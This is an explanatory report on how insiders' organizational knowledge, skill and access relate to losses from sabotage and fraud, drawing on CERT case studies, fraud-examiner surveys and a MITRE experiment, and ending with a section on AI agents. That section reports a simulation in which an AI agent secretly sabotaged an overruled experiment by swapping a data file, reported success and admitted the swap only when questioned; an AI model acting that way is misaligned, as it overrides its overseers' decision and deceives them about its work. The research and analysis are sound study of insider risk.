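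In other cases, the backups were damaged by chance. A database specialist deleted crucial data from her former employer's system when its backups were faulty, and 115 employees spent 1,800 hours recovering and re-entering the data. A cable company also found that its backups were damaged after a former employee deleted the software that inserted local commercials into its broadcasts. It could not show the commercials for ten days and lost about $20,000 a day. The studies give no indication that either insider knew about the faulty backups.

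More elaborate methods of sabotage did not necessarily cause greater losses. A network administrator planted code that wiped three company servers, and wiped them again two days after the company had recovered. The company put its loss at $237,550. In another case, a contractor got into a control room where the computers were already logged in and deleted the software on three servers, causing more than $200,000 in damage. Keeney and colleagues mention no special code in the contractor's case. The losses were similar, though two cases are too few to establish a rule.

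The 2008 study has the only direct comparison in these volumes of losses by type of job. Among the 42 organizations that lost money, 30 lost less than $400,000 and 12 lost more. Technical employees caused 80% of the smaller losses, while non-technical employees caused 75% of the larger ones. If these are percentages of incidents, only three of the 27 incidents involving technical staff cost more than $400,000, compared with nine of the 15 involving non-technical staff. Kowalski, Cappelli and Moore conclude that non-technical insiders caused more financial damage overall.

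This gap is too wide to be easily explained by chance, but it may come from the type of crime rather than the person. The sample combines sabotage with fraud and theft, and the study does not break down losses by job within each crime. In its most expensive case, an employee who processed health insurance claims let accomplices submit false ones, which cost the company nearly $20 million. In another, a payroll employee gave an associate the personal details of 1,500 colleagues, and the resulting identity theft caused over $1 million in damage. If technical staff mostly committed sabotage and non-technical staff mostly committed fraud, the comparison shows only that fraud was more expensive in this sample, not that skilled saboteurs do less damage than unskilled ones.

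One of the largest losses caused by a technical employee depended on both technical skill and organizational knowledge. A network administrator had designed and built his company's email server before leaving for a better-paid job. The company let him keep his email account, and he used it to crash the server. When the company asked him to help repair it, he gave himself a way back in. He read executives' email, told staff about one another's bonuses, tried to discourage new recruits and passed information about bids to competitors. The company went out of business and estimated the damage at more than $7 million. It may have blamed him for too much of its failure, but if the estimate is even roughly right, most of the harm came from giving information to people who could use it, which is closer to organizational knowledge than to programming.

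Kowalski, Cappelli and Moore suggest that privileged access may matter more than whether someone's job is technical. They don't compare losses by level of access, so this is a plausible reading of their cases rather than something they measured. There is strong evidence that people with technical jobs commit most of the sabotage. However, how much the organization loses depends less on the saboteur's skill than on what they could reach and whether the organization could recover it.

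## Length of service and rank

Surveys of fraud investigators have repeatedly found that employees with long service or senior posts tend to cause larger losses when they steal from their employer. Tenure is the closest proxy these surveys have for organizational knowledge, but its link to larger losses may also reflect the trust, promotion and access that come with time.

The largest source is *Occupational Fraud 2026*, part of a survey series that the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) has published since 1996. It covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories, compared with 67 insider cases in the 2012 study of financial fraud by Cummings and colleagues.

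### How the fraud examiners' survey works

ACFE ran the survey online between July and September 2025. It asked each examiner to describe the largest occupational fraud they had investigated since January 2024 and answer questions about the offender, the victim and the method. Occupational fraud means using one's job for personal enrichment by deliberately misusing the employer's resources, so the survey leaves out sabotage done for revenge. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. ACFE received 10,276 responses, of which 2,402 were usable.

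The survey includes many cases that the CERT files miss, because only 54% of its cases went to law enforcement. But each examiner described only their largest case, and about 29% had investigated more than 20 frauds in the previous two years, so the survey leaves out most small frauds. A clerk's petty theft is included mainly when the examiner had nothing larger to report.

As in the CERT files, the clerks' frauds in the survey probably cost more than clerks' frauds in general. An executive's fraud is more likely to be an examiner's largest case, so fewer executive frauds are left out. If so, the true gap in losses between clerks and executives is wider than the one ACFE reports. The shares of cases by rank or tenure also don't measure how common each kind of offender is.

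The losses are heavily skewed, as in the CERT studies. The median loss was $104,000 and the average was $1,457,000, even after ACFE capped the largest 2.5% of losses. ACFE therefore mostly compares medians.

### Losses by rank

ACFE sorts offenders into three broad ranks. It calculated the monthly figures in the table by dividing the median loss by the median duration.

| Rank | Cases | Lower quartile | Median loss | Upper quartile | Median duration | Loss per month |
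|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 838 | $10,000 | $50,000 | $305,000 | 8 months | $6,300 |
| Manager | 845 | $30,000 | $125,000 | $564,000 | 14 months | $8,900 |
| Owner or executive | 333 | $96,000 | $475,000 | $3,200,000 | 23 months | $20,700 |

The median loss for owners and executives was more than nine times that for employees. Frauds by owners and executives lasted nearly three times as long and cost over three times as much per month, so duration and monthly loss contributed about equally to the gap. Still, rank is a poor predictor of the loss in any one case. A quarter of employees' frauds cost $305,000 or more, well above what a typical manager's cost, and a quarter of executives' frauds cost $96,000 or less.

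The executives' figure partly reflects how ACFE measures loss. When an offender falsified the company's accounts, ACFE recorded the size of the misstatement, because the direct losses fall on many people and are hard to estimate. The median recorded loss from these frauds was $1 million. They occurred in 20% of cases committed by executives and upper management, compared with 6% of all cases.

The gap in median loss between ranks also varies by region. In the United States and Canada, executives' median loss was more than ten times that of employees. In Sub-Saharan Africa, the medians for all three ranks fell between $78,000 and $135,000. How much more a senior person can take may depend on characteristics of the organizations, such as how much money they hold, although ACFE doesn't test this.

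Cummings and colleagues also found that managers' frauds cost more than other employees'. They knew the positions of 61 of the 67 insiders in their study, and 31 of those 61 were managers, supervisors, vice presidents or bank officers. The median damage was $200,106 for managers and $112,188 for non-managers. (The study's executive summary mistakenly calls these figures averages.) Managers' frauds lasted 33 months on average, against 18 for the others.

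Managers' median damage was 1.8 times that of non-managers, and their frauds lasted 1.8 times as long. This suggests that both groups took about $6,000 a month and that managers' frauds cost more because they lasted longer. The monthly figure is rough because it is a median divided by an average.

Average damage gives a similar result once the largest case is left out. Managers caused an average of $1,502,736 in damage, but the researchers say one extreme case inflated that figure. If that was the $28 million case, the other 30 managers averaged about $620,000, or roughly $19,000 a month, compared with $16,000 a month for non-managers.

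Cummings and colleagues think managers' frauds may have lasted longer because managers had better access to information and less supervision. In their model of how managers commit fraud, a manager can also change a business process, sometimes by manipulating the staff who carry it out. This relies on authority, though the manager also needs to know the process to change it in a way that helps the fraud.

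Some managers needed only the access that came with the job. A man who ran an identity theft scheme, and who had earlier met a branch manager's father in prison, offered the manager $1,000 for each customer account. Over three months the manager passed on the details of 25 people, and the gang withdrew $228,000. Investigators traced the leak to him through the bank's access logs. He caused more damage than the typical manager in the study, in much less time. He had to know how to look up customers' records, but there is no sign that he needed to know much else about the bank.

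### Losses by tenure

ACFE also asked how long the main offender had worked for the organization when the fraud occurred.

| Tenure | Share of cases | Lower quartile | Median loss | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 10% | $10,000 | $50,000 | $240,000 |
| 1 to 5 years | 45% | $20,000 | $100,000 | $494,000 |
| 6 to 10 years | 23% | $30,000 | $138,000 | $984,000 |
| More than 10 years | 21% | $32,000 | $200,000 | $1,100,000 |

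The median loss was four times as high for offenders with more than ten years' service as for those in their first year. However, 55% of offenders had served five years or less, though this may only reflect how many employees are that new.

Other editions of the survey found the same pattern. ACFE's *Fraud at the Top* (2018) gives median losses of $40,000 for offenders in their first year and $241,000 for those with more than ten years. In ACFE's *Profile of a Fraudster*, a summary from another edition, offenders with at least six years' service caused twice the loss of those with less. Each edition covers new cases, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but repeating the survey doesn't remove the biases that all editions share.

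In the 2026 figures, the difference between the two longest-serving groups is mostly among the larger frauds. The lower-quartile loss was $30,000 for people with six to ten years' service and $32,000 for those with more than ten, while the median losses were $138,000 and $200,000. This may be because some long-serving people reach positions where they can take much more. If experience made everyone better at fraud, the smaller frauds should have been larger as well.

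Cummings and colleagues found that, in the 47 insider cases with known dates, more than five years passed on average between hiring and the first known fraud, and detection took almost 32 months more. They looked for a common event that might have set off the frauds, such as a divorce, a bankruptcy or a change of duties, and found none. Five years is long enough to learn an organization's checks, but also to earn trust or run into money trouble.

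These dates show a problem with using tenure to predict damage. The average insider in those cases had worked for the victim for nearly eight years when the fraud was discovered, and had been committing it for more than two and a half of those years. Counting service up to the day of discovery therefore gives longer tenure for longer frauds, since someone hired 11 months ago cannot have run a two-year fraud. Longer frauds also cost more. In the 2026 survey, the median loss was $40,000 for frauds caught within six months and $1,115,000 for those that lasted more than five years. Some link between tenure and loss would therefore appear even if long service taught people nothing.

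### Comparing people of the same rank

Long-serving employees often get promoted, so the link between tenure and loss might simply reflect rank. In 2018 the ACFE tested this by comparing losses within each rank between offenders with up to five years' service and those with six or more. The longer-serving group caused larger losses at every rank.

ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2022* (2022) compared dollar figures for people with five years of service or less and people with more than ten, leaving out those in between.

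| Rank | Median loss, 5 years or less | Median loss, more than 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | $36,000 | $127,000 |
| Manager | $100,000 | $240,000 |
| Owner or executive | $280,000 | $616,000 |

Long service was associated with losses 3.5 times as high among employees, 2.4 times among managers and 2.2 times among owners and executives. A long-serving employee typically caused a larger loss than a manager who had joined within the past five years, so promotion can't account for the whole link between service and loss. Rank still matters a great deal. Among people with five years of service or less, executives caused nearly eight times the loss that employees did.

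Tenure had the largest effect among people with the least formal authority. This might be because knowing how things work helps most when a person can't order others to cooperate. But the ranks are broad. "Employee" covers both a cashier hired last month and a bookkeeper who has run the payroll alone for 15 years, and the bookkeeper can reach far more money. The comparison therefore holds job level roughly constant but not access. ACFE also doesn't report how many cases are in each of the six groups, so it is hard to judge how reliable each median is.

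Regression can separate the factors better because it estimates the effect of each while holding the others constant. In *Thieves from within*, Peltier‐Rivest and Lanoue (2012) applied it to a 2006 ACFE survey of fraud in Canada. When they examined rank, gender, education and collusion separately, each appeared to affect losses. When they controlled for the overlap between these characteristics, only rank and collusion remained statistically significant.

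The regression findings do not include tenure, so they support the importance of rank but do not show whether tenure matters beyond rank. The best available evidence on that question is ACFE's comparison of medians within ranks.

### Why longer service might raise losses

ACFE attributes the link to knowledge. In 2018 it wrote that long-serving offenders probably understand an organization's controls and their gaps better, and so commit and conceal fraud more effectively. In 2022 it described fraud as a skill that people improve with time. This interpretation is reasonable, but ACFE reports no measure of what each offender knew about the controls.

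In the 2022 figures, the median loss was $90,000 for people with five years of service or less and $250,000 for those with more than ten. Their frauds typically lasted 10 and 24 months respectively, which works out at about $9,000 a month for the newer group and $10,400 for the longer-serving one. Long-serving offenders took only slightly more per month, so most of the extra loss came from their frauds going undetected for more than twice as long.

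Knowing how the organization checks its staff would help someone avoid detection. Being trusted would also help, as it helped the accountant who had sole charge of her clients' accounts. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in the 2026 survey, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Employees may be less likely to report a colleague they have liked or feared for a decade.

ACFE's data on behavior suggest that other factors were also involved. Among the long-serving offenders, 19% were unwilling to share duties or had other control issues, compared with 11% of the newer ones. Keeping colleagues away from the records makes a fraud harder to find, but only someone who already controls the work can do it. Long-serving offenders were also more likely to have an unusually close relationship with a supplier or customer (25% against 17%). Knowing which supplier would pay a bribe is organizational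 knowledge that people can build up over years. The examiners already knew the person was guilty when they reported these behaviors, which may have affected what they remembered.

Long-serving offenders were also somewhat more likely to work with others (64% of cases against 56%). In the 2026 survey, frauds by three or more people had a median loss of $324,000, compared with $55,000 for people acting alone, but both typically lasted 12 months. Since collusion was associated with taking money faster and tenure mainly with taking it for longer, differences in collusion are unlikely to explain much of the tenure gap.

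Knowledge of internal controls is also less useful where those controls are missing. Examiners in 2026 blamed a lack of internal controls for 33% of the frauds and a lack of management review for another 18%. Insiders overrode existing controls in 19%, which may require knowledge of the controls, authority over the people who run them, or both. In many of the other cases, a long-serving offender's main advantage may have been knowing that nobody checked.

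Newer and long-serving offenders may also have differed from the start. In the 2022 survey, newer offenders were more than twice as likely as long-serving ones to have been fired or punished for similar conduct before. People who steal carelessly soon after joining tend to get caught and leave, so offenders with over ten years' service are mostly people who stayed honest for years or hid their thefts well. That would make long-serving offenders look more skilled even if none of them had improved.

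Median losses in 2026 also rose with age, from $18,000 for offenders under 26 to $850,000 for those over 60, a much steeper rise than the one for tenure. An older person who joined last year knows little about the organization but may have experience from elsewhere and a senior job. Each of these age groups has only 50 to 65 cases, and ACFE doesn't separate age from tenure or rank. Still, the pattern suggests that part of the apparent effect of long service may come from being further along in a career.

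In *Beyond Bankman-Fried*, an article from ASIS International, a professional body for security managers, ACFE vice president Andi McNeal says executives have several advantages at once. They can override controls, they know the business and its weak points, and people trust what the boss tells them to do. The survey records whether someone was an executive, but not how much each of these advantages contributed.

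### IT staff, accountants and education

ACFE also reports losses by department, which allows a rough comparison between people with technical jobs and people whose jobs depend on knowing the business.

| Department | Cases | Lower quartile | Median loss | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive and upper management | 198 | $90,000 | $345,000 | $2,650,000 |
| Finance | 120 | $36,000 | $200,000 | $2,000,000 |
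| Accounting | 261 | $36,000 | $164,000 | $600,000 |
| Information technology | 74 | $30,000 | $150,000 | $600,000 |
| Customer service | 214 | $13,000 | $50,000 | $246,000 |

Losses caused by IT staff and accountants were almost the same. The 2022 survey also found similar median losses, $150,000 for IT and $155,000 for accounting. The 2012 study found that accountants caused far larger losses than technical staff, but that comparison involved only ten people, so the ACFE result is much more reliable.

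IT staff should have caused larger losses than accountants if technical skill strongly increased how much a fraudster could take, and smaller losses if knowledge of the organization's finances did. The figures support neither prediction, but department is a weak proxy for both skill and knowledge. An IT manager can take bribes from an equipment supplier without any programming skill, and a good accountant may know little about how the audit department works. ACFE doesn't divide the departments by rank, so a difference in seniority could also hide a difference between the two groups. The survey covers only fraud, so it doesn't measure how much damage technical staff do through sabotage.

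Internal auditors would make a better test of knowledge, since they know an organization's checks better than almost anyone. But only seven of the offenders in 2026 worked in internal audit, too few for ACFE to report a median.

Education is the survey's closest measure of ability that carries over from one employer to another. Median losses rose from $55,000 for offenders with a high school education or less to $145,000 for those with a university degree and $234,000 for those with a postgraduate degree. A degree may be in any subject, so these figures are weak evidence about computer skill. ACFE's 2018 *Report to the Nations* suggests that educated offenders may have better technical abilities or knowledge, but also notes that about 68% of those with degrees were managers, owners or executives. A similar overlap may explain why education stopped mattering in the Canadian regression once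 the model included rank.

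## Separating knowledge from access

Employees who know an organization well usually have more access to its systems and money, and often more authority over its staff. Accountants, managers and long-serving employees may cause larger losses because of this access and authority, and their knowledge may add little or nothing.

According to Cummings and colleagues, this can happen because privileges often build up over years of employment and employers don't examine them closely until it is too late. Someone who moves from the counter to the loans desk to the back office may keep the permissions from each job. After 15 years she knows how all three departments work and can log in to all three systems.

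In their figures, insiders who stole personal data had served 7.5 years on average when their employers fired them, compared with 11.2 years for other insiders. The personal-data cases, which include some outsiders, also involved younger offenders (32 on average, against 40) and a smaller share of managers (22% against 53%). These frauds were typically shorter, and their median loss was less than a third as large. Tenure, age, rank or the type of crime could each explain the smaller losses.

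Researchers often mention knowledge and access together without asking which matters more. *VISTA*, a classification of insider threats (Renaud, Warkentin and colleagues, 2023), argues that insiders can do far more damage than outsiders because they have both. *An Empirical Validation of Malicious Insider Characteristics* (Liang, Biros and Luse, 2016) also credits both. But the US government's cybersecurity agency, which *VISTA* quotes, defines an insider as anyone with either authorized access to an organization's resources "or knowledge of" them. To find out which matters more, it would be most useful to study people with only one of the two.

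### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that an insider's loss depends only on access: insiders with high access cost their employer $200,000 and those with low access cost it $50,000. Knowing the organization makes no difference. However, 80% of the insiders who know it well have high access, compared with 20% of the others. With 100 insiders of each kind, the averages are:

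| Insiders (invented) | High access, $200,000 each | Low access, $50,000 each | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know the organization well | 80 | 20 | $170,000 |
| Do not know it well | 20 | 80 | $80,000 |

The first average is 0.8 × $200,000 + 0.2 × $50,000, and the second is 0.2 × $200,000 + 0.8 × $50,000. The whole $90,000 gap comes from access, but a researcher who recorded only knowledge and losses would find that knowledgeable insiders cost more than twice as much, and might conclude that knowledge makes insiders more dangerous. Statisticians call this confounding, which happens when a third factor produces a link between two others.

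The usual remedy is to compare people with the same access. In this example, that removes the gap, because everyone with high access causes a $200,000 loss whatever they know. But this only works with a good measure of access, and rank is a rough one. Suppose half of the ordinary employees who know the organization well have high access, compared with 10% of the others. Their average losses would be $125,000 and $65,000, a $60,000 gap among people of the same rank, even though knowledge still has no effect. This could explain the fraud examiners' finding that long-serving employees cause larger losses than newer ones of the same rank.

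Controlling for access can also correct too much, because knowledge can be the reason someone has access. The customer service representative who canceled bills with his supervisor's password could do so partly because he knew she was on sick leave. If the knowledgeable insiders in the example had gained their extra access through what they knew, the $90,000 would be a real effect of knowledge, and comparing only people with equal access would hide it.

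It therefore matters whether the employer granted the access or the insider obtained it. One bank gave a loan processor full rights to read and change loan records. She took out two legitimate loans totaling $39,000, then repeatedly raised the amounts in the system and withdrew the difference. She had stolen about $112,000 when a routine audit found that her loan file was missing documents, which she had removed to hide the fraud. The bank had given her the access she needed, and she either didn't know or didn't consider what the auditors would look for.

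### Weaknesses in the case files

Even with a perfect measure of access, the case files would be a poor basis for comparing losses, because they contain only insiders who did harm, almost all of whom were caught. Insiders who knew the checks well enough to never be detected are missing from them. If such people take large amounts, the files understate how much knowledge adds to losses.

Looking only at prosecuted cases can also hide a real difference in losses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90% of newcomers' frauds cost $10,000 and 10% cost $100,000, while experienced employees' frauds are split evenly between the two amounts. Newcomers would average $19,000 and experienced employees $55,000. If victims went to the police only about the $100,000 frauds, both groups would average $100,000 in the case files.

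Victims seem to decide whether to report partly by the size of the loss. *Inside out* (Hutchings and Collier, 2019) cites a Swiss survey in which only 29.3% of the commercial sector and 9.5% of the financial sector reported employees' crimes to the police. Organizations were most likely to report large financial losses and least likely to report breaches of company secrecy. If US banks are similarly reluctant to report, the banking cases are a small and unusual selection.

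Hutchings and Collier studied cybercrimes in the United Kingdom from 2010 to 2018 and found that police officers and police staff were the largest group of workplace offenders. They think this probably reflects which organizations pursue criminal action against their own staff. In the 2012 fraud study, victims took an average of nearly five months after discovering a fraud to ask law enforcement for help, which gave them time to decide whether a case was worth pursuing. Cummings and colleagues suggest that the victims who asked for help may have had a better chance of recovering their money or have needed the police to search premises or make an arrest.

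Missing data make the comparisons even less certain. Keeney and colleagues based each percentage only on the sabotage cases with the relevant information. They knew whether the saboteur could program in only 28 of 49 cases, and 24 of those 28 saboteurs could. The true share could be anywhere from 49%, if none of the other 21 could program, to 92%, if all of them could. In the 2012 study, 45% of the cases lacked information on who detected the fraud and how. This gap is serious because the most likely way for knowledge to increase losses is by helping a fraud go undetected for longer.

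The samples are also too small to separate the effects of knowledge, skill and access. Sorting insiders as high or low on each creates eight groups. The 67 insiders in the 2012 study would average about eight per group, and some groups would be nearly empty because these traits tend to go together. The sabotage cases are even more lopsided, since about 90% of the saboteurs started with administrator or other privileged rights, leaving only about five who did not.

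Most of these comparisons also measure damage only in money. An application developer laid off just before Christmas used a former coworker's username and password to get into his old company's network. He put pornographic images on its website and emailed every customer that the site had been hacked, including that customer's own usernames and passwords. About six weeks later he got in again, reset all the network passwords and changed 4,000 pricing records. The court ordered him to pay $48,600 in restitution, which may not reflect the trust the company lost. He needed to know the business to choose attacks that would embarrass it.

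### Saboteurs who had lost their access

People who leave a job usually lose their access but keep what they know, so former employees help separate the effects of the two. In the 2005 sabotage study, 59% of the insiders no longer worked for the organization. Of all the insiders, 43% had authorized access when they attacked, 26% had left but could still attack because their employer had not disabled their access, and 31%, or about 15 people, attacked after their access had been disabled.

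Keeney and colleagues attribute these last attacks partly to what the insiders still knew about the organization's policies, procedures, technology and security measures. One insider had reported a weakness in the system to management, who never fixed it, and he exploited it after he was dismissed. He no longer had permission to use the system, but he knew about a flaw that an outsider would have had to find.

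This is the best evidence in the case files that knowledge can matter without authorized access. These 15 or so attacks could not have happened if insiders could do harm only through the permissions they held. Renaud and colleagues surveyed 154 executives, and one of the eight themes in the answers was former employees who use their inside knowledge to cause harm, though the survey recorded opinions and did not count incidents.

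But an insider whose account was disabled could often still get in. In a third of the sabotage cases, the insider used someone else's username and password, and in a fifth he used an unauthorized account he had created. Of the 26 victims with data on shared accounts, 65% had not changed the passwords when an employee left. The laid-off developer, for example, no longer had permission but could still get in with a coworker's login.

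A remembered password is both knowledge and access, and it would work equally well for a stranger who bought it. Knowing which data has no backup is different because it helps someone decide what to attack. Keeney and colleagues do not report how many of the 31% relied on each kind of knowledge.

Some insiders also prepared the attack while they still had access. The administrator at the defense manufacturer, for example, planted his logic bomb before the company fired him. Attacks like his happen after dismissal but depend on earlier access. Disabling his account could not have stopped the bomb unless someone had also found the code.

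Technical skill is another explanation, since 86% of the saboteurs held technical jobs. The attackers who had lost their access also seem to have started with a great deal of it. Of the 57% of saboteurs who received system administrator rights when they were hired, 38% attacked after their employer had disabled their access. Of the 33% who started with other privileged access, 20% did the same. Together these attackers make up about 28% of all saboteurs, which is nearly all of the 31% who attacked after losing access.

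A former consultant who had set up an organization's network could still log in to its administrator account after his contract ended. The new system administrator noticed someone probing the network and tightened its security. The consultant got in anyway, installed a tool for controlling the system remotely and used what he learned to break into more accounts. Law enforcement took several weeks to trace him. He knew the network because he had built it, but building it also took technical skill, and a skilled stranger might have managed the same attack with more effort.

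Former employees with no technical background would be a better test. The study had about seven insiders in non-technical jobs, but the researchers don't report how many of them had lost their access. They also don't compare the losses from attacks with and without authorized access. The cases of former employees show that sabotage is possible without authorized access, but not that those who knew more did more damage. The files also exclude people who tried to get back in and failed, so they can't show how often knowledge was enough to get back in.

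### Insiders compared with outsiders

Outsiders usually start with neither an insider's permissions nor an insider's knowledge. Cummings and colleagues included 13 frauds by outsiders to compare informally with their 67 insider cases. They chart the average and median damage for each group but do not discuss the difference.

Their other averages allow a rough estimate. The 80 cases cost about $61.5 million in total, of which the 61 insiders whose positions were known caused about $55.2 million. That leaves about $6.3 million for the 13 outsiders and the six insiders whose positions were unknown. The outsiders therefore cost at most about $480,000 each on average, while the insiders cost at least $820,000.

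Much of the gap comes from one $28 million fraud, which must have been committed by a manager, since no other group's losses add up to that much. Without it, the insiders' average falls to between $410,000 and $510,000, depending on how much of the $6.3 million the six unclassified insiders caused. If they caused almost none of it, the outsiders' average would be slightly higher than the insiders'. The data therefore do not show that insiders typically cause larger losses.

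The two groups also differed in the types of fraud they committed. Seven of the 13 outsider cases involved personal data, compared with 20 of the 67 insider cases, and frauds that used personal data cost about a fifth as much on average as other frauds. This would lower the outsiders' average loss even if both groups caused equal losses within each type of fraud.

At least seven of the outsiders used non-technical methods, so not all of them were skilled hackers. Even a clear difference in losses between insiders and outsiders would combine the effects of knowledge and access, since insiders usually have more of both.

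Hutchings and Collier compared insiders with outsiders in a larger sample drawn from news reports and police press releases. They could classify 635 cases, 149 of which took place in the course of employment or after it ended. The workplace offenders were older, with an average age of 37 compared with about 31, and their offenses were less technical. They were also less likely to work with others or to commit crimes that crossed borders.

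The researchers interpret this as crime that follows opportunity. Someone whose job already gives him access to a database does not need malware to get into it. The finding helps explain why insiders use simple methods, but it does not show whether those methods cause less damage, because the database of cases does not measure losses. Insiders were less likely to go to prison, but imprisonment is a poor measure of harm because courts also consider factors such as breach of trust and the use of technical skill, and some of the cases had not yet reached a verdict.

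### The MITRE experiment

An experiment can separate factors that occur together in real cases, because the researcher assigns them. For *Human Behavior, Insider Threat, and Awareness* (2009), Caputo, Stephens and colleagues recruited 61 employees of MITRE, the US research organization, and randomly assigned each to play a malicious or a benign insider.

Both groups had the same task of gathering information on biosecurity from the company's internal network and the internet. Each participant had 10 hours, spread over seven days, and worked on a laptop that recorded what they did. In both scenarios the participant had fallen into financial difficulty. The malicious insiders had accepted a better-paid job elsewhere that required them to bring inside information about a sensitive contract. The benign insiders were researching the topic for an important team and would earn a promotion for excellent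 work.

The researchers told participants that they were testing software against keystroke logging, so that people would agree to monitoring without learning its real purpose. The person running the sessions didn't know the hypotheses either. Afterward, the researchers removed some participants who had not completed the task properly or had guessed what the study was about. The final groups had 26 malicious and 25 benign participants (Caputo, 2009, *Cyber Security and Insider Threat*).

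The malicious group handed over an average of 375 megabytes, more than five times the benign group's 69. Malicious participants ran more searches, downloaded as many documents as they could find and tended to keep them whole, while benign participants spent more time selecting and organizing what they found. Malicious participants also split the work into more sessions and sometimes opened a search engine's saved copies of pages, apparently to avoid the monitoring. They looked up relevant people and projects, and went through project sites and colleagues' shared folders instead of searching for the details directly.

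Because the researchers assigned the roles at random, the two groups should have been similar on average in skill, knowledge of MITRE and access. The difference in behavior therefore probably came from intent, a much firmer conclusion than can be drawn from the case files. But this result doesn't show what happens when knowledge or skill varies and intent stays the same.

Someone who knows the organization may find it easier to locate files through the people who work on a project. Caputo and colleagues did not report whether participants who knew MITRE better gathered more. They chose their sample to reflect the range of job experience at MITRE, and it included administrative, technical and managerial staff. If the three types were evenly represented, the malicious group had only about nine of each, too few for a reliable comparison.

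The amount of data taken is a poor measure of damage, since one short document can be worth more than a full disk. *Detecting Insider Theft of Trade Secrets* (Caputo, Maloof and Stephens, 2009) reports an experiment meant to help employers recognize insiders who steal information. The experiment was part of MITRE's work on a detection system called Elicit, and the paper describes the results as preliminary.

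A similar experiment could test the effect of knowledge directly. Researchers could give every participant the same malicious role and permissions, then tell half how the organization stores sensitive files and when it checks for unusual downloads. Experts could judge how much the stolen material would be worth to a competitor. If the better-informed half took more valuable material or avoided detection more often, differences in access could not explain the result.

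### Studies with a comparison group

Few studies compare insiders who did harm with insiders who did not. *Malicious Insiders*, a study in a journal on information security education, compares 30 of each. It found that signs of avoidant or antisocial personality and disruptive mood distinguished the malicious group, and that people who were both narcissistic and disgruntled tended to attack. The study tested only psychological traits as predictors of who attacks, so it doesn't show whether knowledge or access makes an attack more damaging.

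Liang and colleagues studied a larger set of 133 real offenders using text mining, which uses software to find patterns in written material. They looked for characteristics that many malicious insiders share, so their study also concerns offenders rather than losses. They explain that empirical research on malicious insiders is rare because data are unavailable, and that most studies cover only a few cases.

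No known study estimates losses from knowledge, skill and access together. One may exist, since researchers in criminology, accounting and computer security all publish on insiders. The closest known study is the Canadian regression on fraud losses, but its closest measures of access and skill were rank and education, which are weak proxies.

Neither of the two largest collections, the fraud examiners' survey and CERT's database, directly records what offenders knew about the organization. Researchers could code that knowledge from CERT's case files, for example by noting whether the insider knew when audits were scheduled or which transactions needed a manager's approval. The coders would have to work without knowing how much the insider had taken, so that they didn't count a large loss as proof of inside knowledge.

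## What an AI agent knows about the organization it works in

A company that deploys an AI agent decides much of what the agent knows about the company. It can put its payment rules in the agent's instructions, let the agent search everyone's mail, or do neither. Researchers can make the same choices in a simulation, so they can vary what an agent knows without changing its permissions. They can't do this with the people in CERT's case files, whose knowledge and access usually grew together over years of work.

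### Contextual knowledge and situational awareness

Contextual knowledge is what an agent knows about the particular organization, people and procedures around it. It corresponds to an employee's organizational knowledge and includes facts such as who approves payments, which server has no backup and which manager is on leave. Here, an agent knows a fact if it can use it when choosing what to do.

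Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, such as that it is an AI, whether someone is testing it, and how people monitor it. An agent can have situational awareness without knowing much about the organization it works in, and the reverse. Suppose an agent in an accounts department concludes from odd details in its files that the company is a simulation, but has no idea who approves payments. It might behave well because it thinks it is being watched, and if it did try to steal, it would not know whom to deceive. Suppose another agent has read five years of the finance department's mail and learned that one manager approves small invoices without opening them, but never considers whether anyone logs its own actions. It could plan a good fraud and still be caught the same day from those logs.

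Contextual knowledge and situational awareness overlap when a fact concerns supervision of the agent. For example, a compliance team's review of every message an agent sends is both a company procedure and part of the agent's circumstances. The simplest approach is to count knowledge of such facts as situational awareness, and knowledge of checks that apply to the whole staff as contextual knowledge.

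A model also has general knowledge from its training. It can work out that a company probably requires a second signature on large payments and that auditors are busy at the end of the year, as an experienced accountant could on her first day in a new job. The agent gains contextual knowledge when it learns whether its own employer follows the usual practice. The distinction between general and contextual knowledge is less clear for famous organizations, because a model may have read about their procedures in training.

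Access is different from knowledge, although Apollo Research writes that an insider's authorized access can include a "special understanding" of the organization. An agent with permission to read ten million emails knows only what is in those it has opened. Another agent may know from its instructions that the treasurer approves wire transfers but have no tool for making one. However, an agent can use its reading access to learn about the organization within minutes, so a company that grants wide access should expect the agent to know a great deal.

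### Where an agent's knowledge comes from

An agent can learn about its organization from its instructions, from documents and messages, from stored memory and by exploring the systems it can reach. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which an agent used all four. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent on a fictional project at an AI company. According to its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts, it had been on the project for two months and had become the team's technical lead in practice. A short log of earlier events served as its memory. In the team's Slack messages, it found its own earlier objections to a planned experiment and learned that the project lead had overruled them and restricted where it could post.

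Gemini then inspected the code and found that, before the experiment ran, the program loaded whatever data file was in a temporary folder without checking that it was the approved one. Gemini reasoned that canceling the job would alert the team, who would restart it. Instead, it put a file full of zeros in the folder, so the job finished normally but did not make the change the team had approved. It reported success, and it admitted the swap only when the project lead asked direct questions.

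Making a file of the right shape took some technical skill. To see why a hidden change would work better than an open one, Gemini also had to know who would receive an alert, what they would do next and what the program did not check. A human saboteur might have taken months to learn this, but Gemini learned it in one session because the relevant facts were in messages and code.

Employees learn by doing the work, asking colleagues and making mistakes, and much of what they learn never gets written down. A clerk finds out, for example, which reviewers read closely and which sign anything. An agent can read records from every department in an afternoon, while a clerk mostly knows her own department, but the agent misses whatever nobody recorded and may rely on a procedure that the staff abandoned years ago. It may also start each session with no memory of the last one unless the company stores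 its notes. Length of service is therefore an even less precise measure of knowledge for agents than for people. An agent that received the whole mail archive this morning may know more than one that has run for a year without memory.

Kürtz (2026), in *Towards Modeling Cybersecurity Behavior of Humans in Organizations*, compares an employee's role to an agent's system prompt, and the organization's culture to the model's alignment, meaning how its developers trained it to behave. The paper also compares hallucination, in which a model makes up information, to the guess an employee may make when they want to be helpful but lack a fact. Kürtz offers these comparisons as a starting point for research and doesn't test them. If the last one holds, an agent that knows too little about its employer could do damage by accident, for example by inventing a procedure and following it.

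### The blackmail experiment

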